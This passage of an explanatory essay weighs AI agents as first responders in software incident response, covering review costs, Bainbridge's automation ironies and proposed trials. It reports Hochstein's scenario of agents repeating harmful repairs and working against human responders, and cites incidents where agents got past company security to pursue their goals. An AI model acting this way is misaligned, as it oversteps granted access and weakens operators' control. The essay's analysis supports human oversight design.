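The decision rule gives this plan some support. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 alerts as false alarms and is wrong about ten of them. Reviewing all 1,000 at three minutes each would take 3,000 minutes. If reviewers caught 70% of the errors and each catch saved 60 minutes, the reviews would save only 420 minutes. They would save more time than they took only if each catch saved more than about seven hours on average.

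Anthropic uses an agent as first responder for failures in the system that automatically builds and tests its code. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the engineer who built the agent recalls a colleague messaging at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that the tests had disappeared when someone turned on a feature setting that morning. Finding this would once have taken the engineer an hour. This is one success on Anthropic's own product, and a person noticed the problem first. A wrong answer would also have done little harm, since missing tests do less immediate damage than failed payments.

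### Strange failures and confused responders

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, replied to Tane the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He expects some teams to follow Tane's advice and the agents to fix many incidents, but he worries about the one they can't fix.

Tane assumes that the agent will page a person at that point. In Hochstein's scenario, the agent instead tries a repair, makes things worse and tries again. By the time people join, they face a fault too complex for the agents to fix, plus the effects of all the agents' earlier changes. They may also have to work against agents that are still making changes. A control system has to be complex to handle many different situations, but that complexity makes it hard for people to understand when it fails.

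Hochstein also expects agents to fail in ways that people wouldn't. Hochstein cites security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, where AI agents pursued their goals in ways their makers hadn't expected, and compares this to a teammate who uses unknown software flaws to get past company security and finish a job. Those agents weren't repairing outages, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an operations agent would do something similar.

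Long recommends read-only access during incidents for much the same reason. Any permission powerful enough to be useful is probably also dangerous, and responders who are already confused could also have to undo "a bizarre decision that was implemented at AI speed".

Which outputs need approval depends heavily on whether an agent can detect when a problem is beyond its abilities. The older models that Tran and colleagues tested rarely declined to answer. Newer tools can mark an investigation inconclusive, but they may not do so when they should. A team could require the agent to page someone after one failed repair. That would stop the repeated attempts that Hochstein fears, though not the damage from a bad first attempt.

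Hochstein is less convincing about hard incidents in general. *Synthesis is harder than analysis*, on Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, argues that the worst failures come from unexpected interactions between components. These are hard to understand because engineers divide a system into parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. Hochstein reasons that if the best people struggle with this, AI will too. But an agent can search many parts of a system at once. In another of Somarouthu's cases, the Kiro agent matched every error to its routing record and found that 96.5% came from two of the team's isolated groups of servers. This exposed a hidden bug in another system that the service relied on. An engineer could have done the same, as Somarouthu says, but not across dozens of accounts on a weekend night.

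### Reports that nobody had to think through

Hochstein raised a different objection two months earlier, in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026). Hochstein welcomes using models to gather material for a report, but not to write it. Like Datadog's engineers, Hochstein worries about losing the thinking that people do as they write. If a model writes the explanation, nobody has to ask whether it fits the evidence. The model may invent a connection between two systems or miss one that mattered, and it won't interview the people who were there.

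Hochstein considers this more dangerous than using models to write code or diagnose faults, because code has tests and a diagnosis either helps to end the incident or doesn't, while a report has no obvious test of correctness. Reports do usually get tested less than diagnoses, but a wrong diagnosis can also appear correct. In the payment example, the rollback seemed to work when the certificate job had actually fixed the problem.

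Someone who generates an incident report to save effort is unlikely to spend much effort checking it, so their review may miss errors where they do the most harm. Allspaw says that every timeline reflects choices about which events matter, and asks how an AI decides what to leave out. For example, a timeline that includes the 14:05 deployment but omits the 14:10 certificate expiry could pass a line-by-line review, because every line would be true. It might be better to have the model collect the messages, times and graphs, and have an engineer who was there write the explanation of the cause.

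### Lost practice and Bainbridge's argument

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes could cause trouble by leaving engineers out of practice. The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the human-factors researcher Lisanne Bainbridge. Kalache (2026) summarises it in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* and applies it to incident response. Reed (2026) also applies it to AI in incidents, in a conference talk called *The Ironies of AI²*.

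Automation takes over routine work, so operators get less practice. They remain responsible for new and abnormal situations, which are the hardest, and therefore need more skill and training than before. Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control and practice in simulators.

Suppose an on-call engineer handles 30 incidents a month and an agent takes over 90% of them. The engineer is left with three, mostly difficult ones. Someone who has never diagnosed an ordinary certificate failure will find it harder to diagnose one that occurs alongside two other faults. Their approval is also less reliable, because a reviewer needs to know the system to doubt a plausible diagnosis.

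Kalache points to aviation, where engine failures are so rare that a pilot may never experience one outside a simulator. US rules therefore require airline captains to have recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months. On TransAsia Airways Flight 235, the crew misidentified an engine problem shortly after take-off, and the aircraft crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. The crash shows how little time people may have to diagnose a problem correctly, but it does not show that automation had weakened the crew's skills.

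Kalache thinks that watching an agent work or reading its explanation can't replace practice. He works at Rootly, an incident-management company that has partnered with Uptime Labs on simulated outages, so his recommendation is close to something his employer offers. A cheaper option is to have engineers investigate some routine incidents themselves, with the agent's diagnosis hidden until they have written down their own.

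### Evidence that would decide between them

Tane suggests a test that any team could start this week. The team picks its noisiest alert, has an agent post its assessment before an engineer looks, and counts over two weeks how often the engineer concludes anything the agent didn't. This takes little effort, but it favours the agent. The engineers see its answer first, which may sway them. And if 95 of 100 alerts are harmless, an agent that always answers "harmless" will agree with a perfect engineer 95% of the time. A fairer test would have the engineers write their conclusions before seeing the agent's, include real outages, and score the engineers and the agent once the true cause is known.

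Kalache makes a prediction that a company could check. The average time to resolve an incident will fall, while complex incidents will take longer. An average can easily hide this:

| | 90 routine incidents | 10 complex incidents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People respond first | 40 minutes each | 180 minutes each | 54 minutes |
| Agents respond first | 10 minutes each | 300 minutes each | 39 minutes |

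If agents solve the easier problems, the incidents that reach people will be harder on average and will take longer even for engineers who are as good as ever. Longer times therefore wouldn't prove that engineers had lost skill. To test for that, the company would have to compare incidents of similar difficulty, ideally graded by someone who doesn't know who responded first.

A stronger test would randomly assign some on-call teams to agent-first response and others to person-first response for six months. Each engineer would handle two simulated outages without an agent, one at the start and one at the end. If the agent-first engineers fell behind the others, that would directly support Bainbridge's argument in this setting. Tane's argument would be stronger if they kept up and their agents paged them early when stuck. There seems to be no published trial like this.

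Hochstein's scenario is harder to test because it may be rare. If an agent makes 300 repairs without doing serious harm, the true rate of harmful repairs could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, if each harmful repair wastes ten hours and a reviewer would catch 70% of them, a review saves 0.01 × 0.70 × 600 = 4.2 minutes on average. A three-minute approval that doesn't prolong an outage could therefore be worth keeping even after 300 repairs without serious harm.
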